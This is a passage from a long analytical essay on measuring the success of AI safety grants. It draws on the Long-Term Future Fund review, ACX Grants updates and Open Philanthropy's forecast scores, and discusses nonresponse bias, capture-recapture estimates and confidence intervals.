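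Some purposes were also hard to test. More than a quarter of the money the fund paid out in April 2019 went to CFAR, MIRI and Ought, an alignment nonprofit, as donations not tied to a particular project. Another grant paid for copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, fan fiction about careful reasoning, for participants in mathematics olympiads. A reviewer could confirm that the books had arrived, but the fund hoped they would influence what gifted teenagers did with their lives.

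Even a specific research grant could leave the standard for success unclear. Alex Turner received $30,000 for work on limiting an AI system's side effects. According to EA Funds, Habryka thought this line of research very unlikely to make much progress on the core problems of alignment. He recommended the grant because he admired how Turner had gone about the work, and because researchers he trusted were more optimistic about the research. If Turner published good papers on side effects, he would meet those researchers' expectations, but Habryka would learn rather little from them.

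Measuring impact directly would have been much harder. In *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations*, the same author worked towards numerical estimates for several organizations but did not produce figures that could rank them.

### Which grants did better?

A review that includes failures can compare them with successes. Sempere reported that grantees with experience in what they had applied to do seemed to have done significantly better. When asked for more detail, Sempere added that individuals had done better than organizations, though there were few organizations, and that conferences and workshops had generally gone ahead as planned.

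Researchers whose projects went less well also seemed to have had less well-defined plans. But the reviewer acknowledged that they might have seen a research direction as less well defined because it hadn't succeeded. This is Denrell's problem of "visionary" and "reckless" managers again, and a complete list of grants doesn't solve it. A second person who didn't know the results could have rated the plans from the 2019 write-ups alone.

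Outsiders can't check any of these patterns because the public table doesn't break the categories down by experience or type of project. Those counts could have been published without naming anyone, though with so few grants, some cells would have pointed to a single person.

### Naming the grants that failed

*What should the norms around privacy and evaluation in the EA community* (Sempere, 2021) described five options, from publishing every evaluation to publishing only the summary. Sempere chose to publish the summary and two evaluations, one of a fairly public figure and one of a person who had been asked for permission.

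The argument for keeping the evaluations private was that a bad public review might upset a researcher with nothing to show for a grant, or lead others to treat them poorly. Most of these researchers had presumably taken a sensible risk that didn't work out, so a bad review would punish them for doing what the fund wanted. The evaluations were also speculative, and a mistake could do disproportionate harm to the grantee. A reader added that public evaluations might discourage people from applying for grants, especially for the speculative projects the fund existed to support.

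On the other hand, Sempere thought readers of the full version could learn more about the fund and point out errors. The chance to catch errors is a considerable benefit here, because the review had two significant mistakes and the grantees are the people most likely to spot them. Sempere did show the private version to some of the fund's managers, and some of them found it at least somewhat useful.

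Both published examples are successes. Two grants picked at random from the 23 would both be successes about a fifth of the time, so this could be chance. But asking grantees for permission also tends to produce this pattern, because people whose projects failed have more reason to refuse. One 2019 grantee publicly offered to have their evaluation published. Publishing evaluations only for volunteers like this would also have produced a sample skewed towards successes.

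A reader suggested a better rule: let grantees veto the publication of their evaluation, but still report whether it was positive or negative. Readers would lose the details of some failures but would still know how many there were. Publishing the details without names would protect grantees less, because the fund had already published each grantee's name, project and amount. Readers can infer something about individual grantees even from the dollar totals in the summary, as CFAR's grant shows.

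Organizations have a weaker claim to privacy than individuals, especially if they ask the public for money. Sempere thought it was generally acceptable to evaluate organizations and public figures. Another reader was unsure whether this extended to people who had asked for money from a fund that raised it from the public, but had never asked the public themselves.

### Later rounds

No one appears to have published a later review of these 28 grants, or a similar review of any newer round. The fund made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million before it closed in 2026, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. The 2021 review therefore covers about 3% of the fund's grants, from a period that readers already thought was quite different from its later years.

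In 2019 Habryka wanted to follow up on grants but said the fund's managers didn't have the time. He expected them to look closely at past results when people applied again. EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) includes new grants to Turner, the AI Safety Camp and Tegan McCaslin, a researcher on AI forecasting, all of whom the fund had supported in April 2019. Managers have a strong reason to check results properly when they are deciding whether to fund someone again. But checking only then misses people who left the field or found a job elsewhere, so a failed project is less likely to get a second look than a successful one.

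In 2024, a critic went through the fund's grants database and picked out a $100,000 grant made in 2022 for a video game about the difficulty of switching off an AI system. Almost two years after the grant, there was no sign of the game. The manager who had evaluated the application agreed that the grant looked bad in retrospect, though the developer might still release something. The critic mentioned many similar cases but didn't calculate what share of the full list they made up.

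In the replies, someone from the fund explained that grantees submitted progress reports every six months. The fund therefore held much of the information that the 2021 review had to search for. Habryka wrote that better public retrospectives would be one of his top priorities if he had more time.

Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* (2023) assessed the fund and recommended it to donors, partly because of the quality of its applicants, but didn't count how the fund's grants turned out. Outside AI safety, GiveWell comes closer with its "lookbacks", which compare its forecast for a grant with what it thinks happened, after talking to grantees and checking programme data. It also counts a result much better than forecast as an error, because the programme may have deserved more money. Habryka has warned donors not to expect GiveWell's level of rigour from anyone funding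 work on the long-term future, where results are much harder to measure. The 2021 review showed that a simple comparison of each grant with its stated purpose doesn't need that rigour.

Newer rounds would be harder for an outsider to review. The May 2021 list has two anonymous grants, and the fund referred two more, worth $120,000, to private donors. EA Funds later let grantees opt out of public reporting altogether (*Public reports are now optional for EA Funds grantees*). People who expect their project to look odd or fail may be more likely to opt out, which would make the public list an incomplete denominator.

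The Transformative AI Fund, which replaces the Long-Term Future Fund, has promised quarterly reports that include an assessment of impact, with the first due before the end of 2026. The totals will include grants that the fund keeps out of its public database.

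## Grantees who do not reply and forecasts that are not scored

A researcher can start from a complete list of grants and still get the success rate wrong, because the grants with missing outcomes may differ from the rest. The 2021 review of the Long-Term Future Fund had very little information on six of its 23 grants. The method of bounds gives the lowest and highest possible success rates by counting all six as failures and then all six as successes. Where the true rate probably lies between them depends on why the information is missing.

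Suppose a funder makes 100 grants, 40 of which succeed, and then emails every grantee to ask how the project went. In each of the following cases, 70 grantees reply and 30 don't:

| Who stays silent | Successes that reply | Failures that reply | Success rate among replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grantees at random | 28 of 40 | 42 of 60 | 40% |
| Mostly failures | 34 of 40 | 36 of 60 | 49% |
| Mostly successes | 22 of 40 | 48 of 60 | 31% |

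In the first case, spam filters catch 30% of the emails regardless of how the projects went. The funder has less information than it wanted, but the replies still give the right rate on average. In the second case, people whose projects failed would rather not write about them, so the rate comes out nine points too high. In the third, the successful grantees are too busy with bigger projects to answer.

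The funder can't tell these cases apart by counting replies, since it gets 70 in each. It could instead pick ten of the 30 silent grantees at random and follow up until it learned how each project turned out. In the second case, six of the 30 silent projects succeeded, so a random ten would include about two successes. Multiplying by three to cover all 30 gives six, and adding the 34 known successes gives the correct rate of 40%. With a sample of only ten, luck could easily move the estimate by a few points.

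### The ACX Grants updates

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, runs a small programme called ACX Grants. In 2025 he asked the recipients from his first two rounds, in 2021 and 2024, for news. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* lists 73 grants, including those whose recipients didn't answer:

| Result of the request | 2021 grants | 2024 grants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
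| Some account of what happened | 23 | 26 | 49 |
| No reply | 13 | 4 | 17 |
| Details private | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Grantee returned the money | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Alexander didn't properly ask | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 40 | 33 | 73 |

Only about seven of the 73 grants were for AI safety, and two of those went to the same Australian lobbying effort. The grants outside AI safety paid for things like a deworming drug and drones that kill mosquitoes. The list therefore can't give a useful success rate for AI safety, but it shows what happens when a funder tries to follow up with every grantee.

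A third of the 2021 grantees didn't reply, compared with an eighth of the 2024 grantees. When the 2021 grants were a year old, Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Project Updates* had an entry for all 40 of them, so people seem to drop out of contact as time passes. (That earlier post introduced its entries as the updates that grantees had sent. Anyone who ignored the first request may be missing from both lists.)

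Some of the silence was surely due to chance. Many grantees told Alexander that his request had gone to their spam folder. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) announced 42 grants for the third round, but two of the winners hadn't yet answered an email asking whether they still wanted the money. At least one of them stood to receive $50,000 and presumably had no reason to avoid replying.

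Grantees rated their own progress in the 2022 update, before any of them stopped replying, so we can test whether silence was also related to progress. The scale ran from 1 to 10, with 5 meaning "about as well as expected". Of the 33 grantees with published ratings, the 11 who didn't reply in 2025 had averaged 6.1, and the other 22 had averaged 7.0. We'd expect a gap in that direction if people with weaker projects are more likely to drop out, but with so few ratings it could easily be luck.

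There are other reasons to doubt that the failures to reply were random. Replying gave grantees free publicity among the blog's readers, and many used it to ask for funding or introductions, which someone who has ended a project doesn't need. Alexander also had the impression that the most successful grantees worked much faster and answered messages sooner than the others.

Still, a grantee who doesn't reply may have done well. Alexander looked for public traces of the silent grantees and found that their results varied widely. He named the Good Science Project, which works on improving federal science funding, among his most impressive grants and said it had influenced Congress. RaDVaC, which had designed open-source vaccines, seemed to have mostly fizzled out. A grantee who was supposed to write forecasting questions had set the work aside, with permission, after getting much larger grants.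 In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, a reader said that another silent grantee had mostly finished a project on disaster modelling and published a peer-reviewed paper. The researcher no longer worked for the organization, which might be why nobody had answered.

The recipients of three of the seven AI safety grants did not reply, but all three were visibly active. One of them, the Tarbell Fellowship for AI journalism, had completed its first class of seven fellows. But Alexander couldn't find the Tarbell programme he was looking for, so the fellowship's survival doesn't show what became of the grant.

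These searches narrow the bounds considerably. If all 17 silent grants counted as missing outcomes, the range for the success rate would be 23 percentage points wide. For six of them, Alexander had nothing more recent than the 2022 update, or nothing at all. If public information were enough to judge the other 11, which is optimistic, the range would shrink to 8 points. The four private results would widen it again.

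Grantees themselves reported most of the available outcomes. In 2022 their ratings averaged 6.5, well above the 5 that meant a project was going as expected. Alexander suggested that they had underestimated their chances when they applied, that they were exaggerating their progress, or that things really had gone better than expected, perhaps because the FTX Future Fund had since given several of them more money. The 6.5 includes some ratings he didn't publish, which must have been somewhat lower on average, since the published ones average 6.7.

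In 2025, Alexander was most impressed by the lobbying and advocacy groups, but he worried that lobbyists might simply be better than scientists at sounding successful. He couldn't judge one biology startup's technical claims because the only evaluator he trusted to understand them had started a competing company.

### How to count the Seattle voting grant

Even a full and honest reply can leave it unclear whether a grant succeeded. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results*, the original announcement of the 2021 round, lists a $10,000 grant for a campaign to bring approval voting to Seattle. Under approval voting, people can vote for as many candidates as they like. The campaign got its proposal onto the November 2022 ballot. The city council then added a rival proposal for instant-runoff voting, in which people rank the candidates, although three council members said they hoped neither would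 pass. The council's proposal narrowly won.

Alexander called this "confusing to evaluate" and asked whether it was a success. But later in the same post, he listed the instant-runoff measure among the things his grantees had already accomplished.

If success means that Seattle adopted approval voting, the grant failed. If it means that the campaign led Seattle to change how it votes, the grant probably succeeded, since the council seems unlikely to have offered an alternative without the campaign's proposal to compete against. If it means better elections, we don't know the outcome yet, because Seattle won't use the new method until 2027. The grantee found it hard to guess whether the new method would be better or worse than the old one.

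At least seven other grantees reported a change of plan. One team was building software to check drug trial designs and rated its progress 10 out of 10 in 2022, but gave the project up after GPT-4 came out and moved into AI safety research. Alexander wrote that ACX Grants "(almost) always approves" of such a move, but still wondered what might have become of the original project. Another grantee had planned to influence how the World Health Organization selects flu strains for vaccines, decided that this wasn't feasible, and spent the money mainly on computer modelling. How a researcher counts these seven grants and Seattle could change the success rate for the whole list by 11 percentage points.

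A funder can avoid some of these arguments by writing down what it expects before it pays. For Seattle, it might have given a 60% chance that the proposal would reach the ballot and a 30% chance that the city would adopt approval voting by the end of 2022. The first would have come true and the second would not have, whatever anyone later thought of the council's alternative. For the drug trial software, the funder could mark the original forecasts as false and record separately that the team had gone on to do something else worthwhile.

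Written forecasts also keep a funder from having to rely on memory. Alexander concluded that when he had liked an idea but doubted it would work, the doubt was almost always correct. That could be a useful lesson for other funders, but it depends on which doubts he remembers. If he had written down a probability for each grant at the time, readers could check his conclusion.

### Open Philanthropy's forecasts

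According to its *Internal Forecasts*, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) began recording numerical probabilities for its forecasts in early 2016, partly to make explicit the predictions that were already influencing its grants. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) examined the results up to March 2022.

The staff member who investigates a possible grant writes a case for it on a form with an optional table for predictions. Each row needs an event and a probability, and preferably a date. After the grant goes through, the predictions enter a database. The investigator usually scores them when the grant comes up for renewal or, if it doesn't, after they come due. Each is scored as true, false or "not assessed".

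In *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?*, a talk at a workshop on forecasting existential risks, Prieto (2022) filled in the form with example forecasts about the workshop's host, the Global Priorities Institute. One gave an 80% chance that the institute would hire at least two postdocs, and another gave a 40% chance that it would run a workshop like this one. The workshop forecast had the comment "I'm here!" and was scored "True".

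By March 2022, Open Philanthropy had made 2,850 forecasts:

| Status | Forecasts |
|---|---|
| True | 382 |
| False | 361 |
| Not assessed | 115 |
| Overdue for scoring | 487 |
| No end date | 57 |
| Not yet due | 1,448 |

Prieto's analysis uses the 743 scored as true or false. It first looks at calibration, which is good if events that someone calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Grouping the published counts into wider bands gives:

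| Stated probability | Forecasts scored | Came true |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20% | 86 | 17% |
| 20–40% | 133 | 33% |
| 40–60% | 251 | 53% |
| 60–80% | 224 | 67% |
| Over 80% | 49 | 80% |

This is fairly good calibration, except for forecasts above 90%, of which only five out of eight came true. Prieto advised the typical investigator to be less certain in such cases, though eight forecasts is a small sample.

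The analysis also uses the Brier score, which measures how far each probability was from what happened:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2.$$

Here $p_i$ is the stated probability, and $y_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A 70% forecast adds 0.09 to the sum if it comes true and 0.49 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who answered 50% every time would score 0.25, and Open Philanthropy's average of 0.217 is only modestly better.

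Prieto splits the score into three parts:

$$0.217 = 0.004 - 0.037 + 0.250.$$

The first part, the penalty for poor calibration, is tiny. The second is resolution, the credit for giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. It was low, at 0.037 out of a possible 0.25. The third is the uncertainty in the events themselves, about half of which happened. Luke Muehlhauser suspected that people can become well calibrated by reflecting on how little they know, but that good resolution takes research into each question. Investigators made most of these forecasts in seconds or minutes.

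About 51% of the scored forecasts came true, but this is not a 51% success rate for grants. Each write-up contained three to eight forecasts, and larger grants tended to have more. The figure also depends on what the investigators chose to predict, since one who forecast only easy milestones would see nearly all of them come true.

It makes more sense to compare the results with the stated probabilities. The published table gives these only in bands of ten percentage points, which imply that between 331 and 405 of the 743 events should have happened; 382 did. Open Philanthropy's grants therefore seem to have met about as many of these predictions as the investigators expected, whereas the ACX grantees, rating themselves after a year, placed themselves well above expectations. The two programmes differ in many ways, but the contrast is consistent with people remembering their original hopes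 as lower than they were.

The totals cover all of Open Philanthropy's causes, including farm animal welfare and global health, so they don't show how well its staff predicted AI safety grants. Only 13% of the forecasts in them were made four or more years ahead. These long-range forecasts were about as accurate as the short-range ones, but Prieto thought investigators might have avoided long-range questions that looked especially hard.

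### Who scores the forecasts, and which ones

Prieto points out two biases in the data. The first is that forecasters usually score their own forecasts. An investigator could choose events that are easy to predict, or resolve an ambiguous case in their own favour, perhaps without noticing. In the 60–80% band, 151 of 224 forecasts came true. If 20 of those were doubtful cases that a stricter scorer would have marked false, the share would fall from 67% to 58%, and the forecasters would look overconfident.

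Outside scorers would help, but Prieto thought much of the information was too confidential to share easily and that judging detailed predictions took a lot of background knowledge. Outsiders might also damage the funder's relationship with grantees by pressing them for answers. A colleague who hadn't worked on the grant could score at least a random sample of the forecasts, which would avoid some of these problems.

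The second bias is that the scored forecasts aren't a random sample. Of the 1,345 forecasts that were due, 602 (45%) had no true or false score, so the share that came true could be anywhere from 28% to 73%. That range is wider than necessary, because some of the 115 unassessed forecasts had a condition that was never met or concerned a grant that never happened. Others were too vague to score or would have taken too much work to check.

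Most of the 602 unscored forecasts were overdue, mainly because they belonged to active grants that Open Philanthropy might renew. If projects that are still running tend to be the better ones, the overdue forecasts would come true more often than the scored ones, and the published results would make the grants look worse than they were. But investigators may also put off scoring grants that disappointed them, which would have the opposite effect. Adding the overdue forecasts would raise the overall share that came true from 51% to 55% if 60% of them came true, and lower it to 47% if 40% did.

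Scoring the 57 forecasts with no end date as they resolved would bias the results toward success, because they could only resolve as true. A prediction that a grantee will hire a director, with no deadline, becomes true on the day the director starts. It never becomes false, because the grantee might still hire someone later. Open Philanthropy was working with its investigators to add dates.

GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) reports results for 198 of the 660 grant forecasts the organization made between 2021 and 2023. Some of the rest were overdue because GiveWell had predicted the results of a future analysis and then hadn't done it. GiveWell also found that it and its grantees often underestimated how long things would take.

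One of these overdue forecasts concerned a charity that installs chlorine dispensers for treating household drinking water. In January 2022 GiveWell gave a 60% chance that by April 2023 it would rate the programme at least six to eight times as cost-effective as giving people cash. By then, it didn't have enough new data to update its estimate. GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better*, a summary of a June 2026 webinar, describes what appears to be the same grant, worth about $65 million. Only about a third as many people were using the dispensers as GiveWell had estimated, and it decided not to renew the funding.

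GiveWell had an ordinary reason for not scoring that forecast, but anyone who looked only at its scored forecasts in 2023 would have missed one of its larger disappointments. The case also shows the danger of relying on grantees to report outcomes. The charity's routine monitoring had suggested much higher use, and the problem was discovered only after a separate study in Kenya prompted independent surveys in Uganda and Malawi.

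Coefficient Giving doesn't seem to have published newer accuracy figures. Tereick (2024) wrote in *New Grantmaking Program* that the forecasting team's internal work would be "less public", though the team would occasionally publish insights. The fund that supported outside forecasting projects became inactive in March 2026, but Coefficient Giving says its own grantmakers still often make predictions about their grants. About three-quarters of the forecasts in the 2022 study looked less than three years ahead, so most of the 1,448 that weren't yet due should be ready to score by now.

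The public record currently consists largely of selected successes. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) summarizes the organization's "biggest wins" and describes some grants that didn't look promising at first, including a $250,000 grant in 2019 to the student side project that became MATS. It also cites the hiring of Lewis Bollard in 2015 to lead the work on farm animals, when the organization published its worry that he might be too inexperienced. Because that doubt is on record, we know that the success wasn't obvious in advance. But this is a selected example in which the doubt proved wrong, and readers would need the other recorded doubts to know how often that happens. The funder made more than 200 grants for technical AI safety in 2025 alone, so a new set of forecast scores could be informative.

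### Milestones and impact

Even an unbiased set of scores would mostly measure whether investigators can predict milestones. Suppose an investigator gives a 90% chance to each of ten events. Nine are routine, such as hiring an assistant or holding a workshop, and all nine happen. The tenth is that the research will work, and it doesn't. The Brier score is 0.09, far better than Open Philanthropy's average, even though the grant failed to achieve its purpose. Prieto made the general point that an event's probability is unrelated to its importance.

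A funder could give the important forecasts more weight, but they are often the hardest to score. An investigator can check whether a grantee published three papers on supervising AI systems. It is much harder to learn whether those papers made any AI system safer, or whether someone else would have written them. Open Philanthropy uses forecasts partly for this reason. It may never learn whether a grant caused a result, but it can check whether results occurred about as often as it predicted.

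GiveWell ran into this difficulty with a programme whose milestone was easy to measure. It had spent $13 million advising Tanzania's government about treating children with pneumonia. During the programme, the share of health facilities that stocked the right antibiotic rose from about 48% to 90%. A forecast of 80% would have come true. But the government was already working towards that goal, so GiveWell couldn't be sure how much of the increase its grants had caused. The best it could do was compare the antibiotic with medicines that the programme hadn't targeted, whose stocks had grown more slowly.

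## From a list of grants to a base rate of success

The 2021 review of the Long-Term Future Fund covered 23 grants, but an outsider could now start from a much longer list. Manifund, a platform where people post project proposals for donors to fund, has merged public grant records into a database called Trace. According to *Announcing Trace*, the database held over 4,500 AI safety grants at launch, worth $2.8 billion and going back to 2003.

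### A procedure

Turning such a list into a success rate takes about eight steps, and most of them come before anyone looks up a grantee.

1. Fix the period, the funders and the kind of work. Judge every grant at the same age, such as three years after payment. Otherwise a funder that has grown quickly will look worse than it is, because most of its grants are recent.
2. Save a dated copy of each funder's list, so that later changes to it don't alter the denominator.
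3. Merge the lists and remove duplicates, counting projects instead of payments.
4. Define the outcomes before looking at any cases. This includes what counts as a hit and how to treat pivots and absorbed ideas.
5. Draw a random sample if the list is too long to check in full.
6. Have two people rate each grant independently, without knowing who funded it.
7. Contact the grantees, then pursue a random sample of those who don't reply until it is clear what happened.
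8. Report the rate with its bounds, the number of missing outcomes and how often the raters disagreed.

The dated copies matter because funders revise their lists. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) records that the 2025 total for one of Coefficient Giving's funds fell from $97 million to about $85 million within weeks, apparently because the funder re-dated or reclassified some grants. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a grant recommendation because of the recipient's public statements. He no longer appears among the year's recommendations, although he had already received an earlier, smaller grant.

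Merging the lists is difficult. Several funders can split the cost of one project, which then appears on several lists, and one payment can fund many projects. Coefficient Giving gave $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact, a training organization that has itself made 1,276 small grants, so adding up both lists could count some of the money twice. Other records are too coarse to use. Trace has 49 records for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which reports making more than 150 grants, and only 9% of the money in those records is itemized. A researcher would have to leave such a fund out or treat the outcomes of most of its grants as missing. Manifund also warns that AI assigned most of Trace's cause labels, so some of the grants labelled as something other than AI safety would be worth checking.

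Some grants may already have a definition of success. According to Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, the funder turns down projects if it isn't sure what success would look like, so its investigators should be able to supply a criterion even when the grant's public description doesn't include one.

A random sample works well for measuring ordinary successes but badly for finding hits. If five of the Long-Term Future Fund's 820 grants were hits, a random sample of 100 would miss all five slightly more than half the time. It would be better to search the whole list for hits, which are easier to notice than ordinary successes, and use the sample only to estimate how often grants meet their aims.

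Rating errors also distort the hit rate more when hits are rare. Suppose that 2% of grants are hits, and that raters recognize 95% of them but also wrongly call 5% of the other grants hits. They would report a hit rate of nearly 7%, and most of the grants they called hits would be mistakes. Hiding the funder's name removes one source of such errors, because a rater who admires a funder may rate its grants too generously. *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* describes a 2016 study of large foundations in which Hurford planned to shuffle the grants and remove the foundations' names before two people ranked them.

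### What the lists leave out

Some of the largest grants are missing from public databases. On 1 November 2026, Coefficient Giving's database didn't include its $160 million grant to the AI safety organization Resolution, or a grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, announced in June that it was finalizing more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience. Five months later, Manifund could not find a list of them.

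We know about these grants because someone announced them. A small private grant that came to nothing would leave no such trace.

Grant lists don't include work done inside companies, such as that of OpenAI's Superalignment team. A base rate calculated from grants therefore describes work that depends on donors, and shouldn't be applied to the whole field.

Grant lists also leave out unpaid work, so funded projects probably have a higher success rate than attempts in general. Sempere suggested that people often work for free first, show that they can do the work and get paid later, which would help explain why experienced grantees seemed to do better. If 100 people try a research direction in their spare time, 30 do well enough to get a grant and 15 of those succeed, the success rate is 50% among grantees but 15% among everyone who tried.

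Rejected applications are the largest omission by number. *We're building grantmaking.ai* describes the funding site's $1 million launch round for small projects, mostly between $5,000 and $50,000. The round funded 33 of 581 applications, or about 6%. Reviewers had endorsed 91, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing from that round. The success rate of the 33 funded projects would be too high an estimate for someone with a new idea who doesn't yet know whether a funder will choose it.

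### Estimating the remainder from two lists

The overlap between two incomplete lists can sometimes be used to estimate how many items are missing from both. Suppose two people separately list AI safety projects that closed between 2018 and 2023. One finds 40 and the other finds 30, with 12 on both lists. If the second list is a fair sample of all closures, the first list includes about 40% of them, because it includes 12 of the 30 on the second list. The total is then about 100. The two lists together contain 58 projects, so about 42 are missing from both.

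In general, if the lists have $n_1$ and $n_2$ entries and share $m$, the estimated total is

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

The missing closures can change a base rate considerably. With 20 known successes and 58 known closures, the success rate is 26%. Adding the 42 unlisted closures lowers it to 17%.

The formula assumes that being on one list makes a project neither more nor less likely to be on the other. *Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence* (Lum and Ball, 2015) tested how much this assumption matters for estimates of killings by US police. Two official lists shared 1,681 killings, and each had between 1,700 and 2,000 that the other lacked. The Bureau of Justice Statistics had assumed that the lists were independent and estimated a total of 7,427. But a killing that attracted press attention was probably more likely to get onto both lists, which makes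 the overlap too large and the estimated total too small. Lum and Ball measured the dependence between similar lists in five other countries, where they had at least three lists to compare. When they applied this to the US figures, they estimated about 10,000 killings, roughly half of them on neither list.

The adjustment is simple to write down. If $a$ projects are only on the first list and $b$ only on the second, the number on neither is

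$$\text{unlisted} = \theta \cdot \frac{ab}{m},$$

where $\theta$ is 1 if the lists are independent and greater than 1 if the same projects tend to appear on both. In the example, $a$ is 28 and $b$ is 18, which gives 42 unlisted closures when $\theta$ is 1 and 126 when it is 3. Lum and Ball's total of 10,000 implies a $\theta$ of about 2.4. Two lists can't reveal $\theta$ on their own, although a third list makes it possible to estimate how pairs of lists depend on each other.

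For lists of AI safety projects, $\theta$ is almost certainly above 1, because their compilers borrow from each other. The 323-event genealogy, for example, includes entries taken from the Shallow Review. The problem is worse for Trace, which merges other lists, so a researcher would have to go back to the separate sources.

Two compilers who never spoke to each other would still tend to find the same prominent closures. Suppose there were 20 prominent closures and 180 obscure ones, and each compiler had an 80% chance of finding each prominent one and a 5% chance of finding each obscure one. Each list would have about 25 entries, about 13 of them shared, and the formula would give a total below 50 instead of the true 200.

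The usual remedy is to estimate the numbers of prominent and obscure projects separately, but these lists would share fewer than one obscure project on average, and if they shared none, the formula would divide by zero. *Multiple Systems Estimation for Sparse Capture Data* (2019), which addresses this problem in counts of human trafficking victims, notes that an empty overlap may be due to chance in small lists, to negative dependence, or to a structural reason why the lists can't overlap. For example, a list of closed organizations and a list of grants to individuals can't overlap because they cover different kinds of recipients.

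Unnoticed matches cause the opposite error. *Capture–Recapture, Epidemiology, and List Mismatches* (Seber, Huakau and Simmons, 2000) covers lists of people with diabetes, where a mistyped detail can make one patient look like two. AI safety organizations change their names often enough to cause similar trouble. If the two compilers failed to recognize three of their 12 shared closures, they would estimate 133 closures instead of 100.

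With careful matching, the overlap formula probably gives a minimum, which can still help someone judge whether a list of closures is nearly complete or has missed most of them.

### How much could luck change the rate?

A small set of grants can have an unusually good or bad run even if a researcher knows every outcome. For $h$ successes in $n$ grants, with $\hat{p} = h/n$, Wilson's method gives a 95% interval of

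$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

For the Long-Term Future Fund's 11 successes in 23 grants, the interval runs from about 29% to 67%.

This interval is relevant only if the 23 grants are used as a sample, and a small one, to estimate how often grants like these succeed. A reader who only wants to know how these 23 turned out doesn't need it.

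The interval also depends on counting the six grants with very little information as failures. Counting them as successes gives 17 in 23, with an interval that reaches 87%. The rate could therefore be anywhere from 29% to 87%, allowing for both luck and missing outcomes. A larger review would reduce only the uncertainty due to luck. With 48 successes in 100 grants and no missing outcomes, the interval would be 38% to 58%, but if a quarter of the outcomes were missing, they would still add 25 percentage points to the range.

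These intervals optimistically assume that the grants' outcomes are independent. The same few managers chose all the grants in two rounds, and some grantees worked in the same small field. If one research direction proved unproductive, several grants could fail together.

Luck matters even more for hits. If the true hit rate is $r$, the chance of seeing none in 23 grants is $(1-r)^{23}$. This falls to 5% when $r$ is about 12%, so a review that found no hits couldn't rule out rates below that. A funder with a hit rate of 5%, which could be excellent, would have no hits in 23 grants about 31% of the time. If the review found one hit, the exact 95% interval for the hit rate would still run from 0.1% to 22%.

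### Do the failures matter if there are a few hits?

Some funders would object that the number of failed grants matters little. In 2016, Open Philanthropy wrote that it was open to supporting work that was "more than 90% likely to fail" if the expected value was high enough, and suspected that a few enormous successes account for much of philanthropy's impact. The Transformative AI Fund expects the same pattern. If one grant in fifty produces most of the value, the total hardly depends on whether 20 or 30 of the others failed.

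*Regranting in 2026* applies this argument to Manifund's own programme, in which selected people make independent grants with its money. Manifund argues that a few successes are enough to show the programme was worthwhile, since most of the value of giving comes from hits. Its main example is $143,000 that four of these people gave in August 2023 to help start Timaeus, a research organization. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which received the $160 million grant. Manifund estimates that if the early money had been a stake in a company, it would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million the whole programme had given away.

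It is right to compare the hit with the whole budget, because the budget includes the cost of every grant that came to nothing. If the other grants did no harm, readers can accept the conclusion without looking them up. But the argument also depends on several other assumptions.

One possibility is that value really is this unequal. Coefficient Giving supports this with famous cases, such as the Rockefeller Foundation's funding of the research behind the Green Revolution in farming, and says that a portfolio with one such success and many failures would probably still have a high impact per dollar. These cases show that enormous successes occur, but not how much foundations have to spend to get one, because the cases were chosen for their success.

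Hurford suspected that stories about hits might be "mere survivorship bias" and proposed testing this by taking the ten largest foundations from 1975 to 2000, adding up the value of their biggest hits and dividing it by everything they had spent. Hurford offered $1,500 for an answer and later raised the offer to $2,000, but the project stalled in August 2017. Most foundations had no public digital records of their grants, and those that did usually had none from before 2000. The claim that hits pay for the failures therefore lacked a figure for total spending in the period that many of its best examples come from.

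The argument also needs a way to recognize and value a hit. The $7.6 million figure measures how much a later funder was willing to give. It will be a poor guide to impact if Coefficient Giving was wrong about Resolution, and funders in this field sometimes follow one another. A venture capital investor can eventually test a valuation by selling the stake, but nobody can sell a share of a nonprofit's effect on AI risk.

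The grant must also have made the difference. If Timaeus had a 50% chance of getting the same start from someone else, Manifund would deserve about half the credit. Half of $7.6 million is $3.8 million, which is less than the programme's budget. Timaeus alone would cover that budget only if Manifund deserved more than about 68% of the credit. The programme may still have been a good use of money, since some of its other grants were presumably worth something, but a few successes aren't enough to prove it.

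Finally, failures may do harm. If one grant in 100 produces 100 units of value and each of the others does half a unit of damage, the damage cancels about half of the benefit. In AI safety this could happen if a clumsy advocacy group makes politicians less willing to meet the next one, or if safety research speeds up dangerous capabilities. Coefficient Giving asks its staff to consider the worst plausible case before making a grant, but a reviewer who looks only at hits would not find out whether any of those cases had happened.

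I would therefore accept the argument for judging a past portfolio, provided that the hit is real and worth far more than the whole budget. The argument is much weaker as advice about what to fund next, because that decision requires knowing how often similar grants fail and what the failures cost.

### Cost per success

The simplest way to account for failures is to divide the cost of all the grants by the number of successes. In the 2021 review, six of the 23 grants did better than expected, so the cost per success was about $134,000. The six grants alone cost $178,500, or about $30,000 each, but that figure understates the cost of a success because the fund couldn't have known in advance which six to choose.

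Missing outcomes put bounds on this figure too:

| Grants included | Total cost | Better than expected | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
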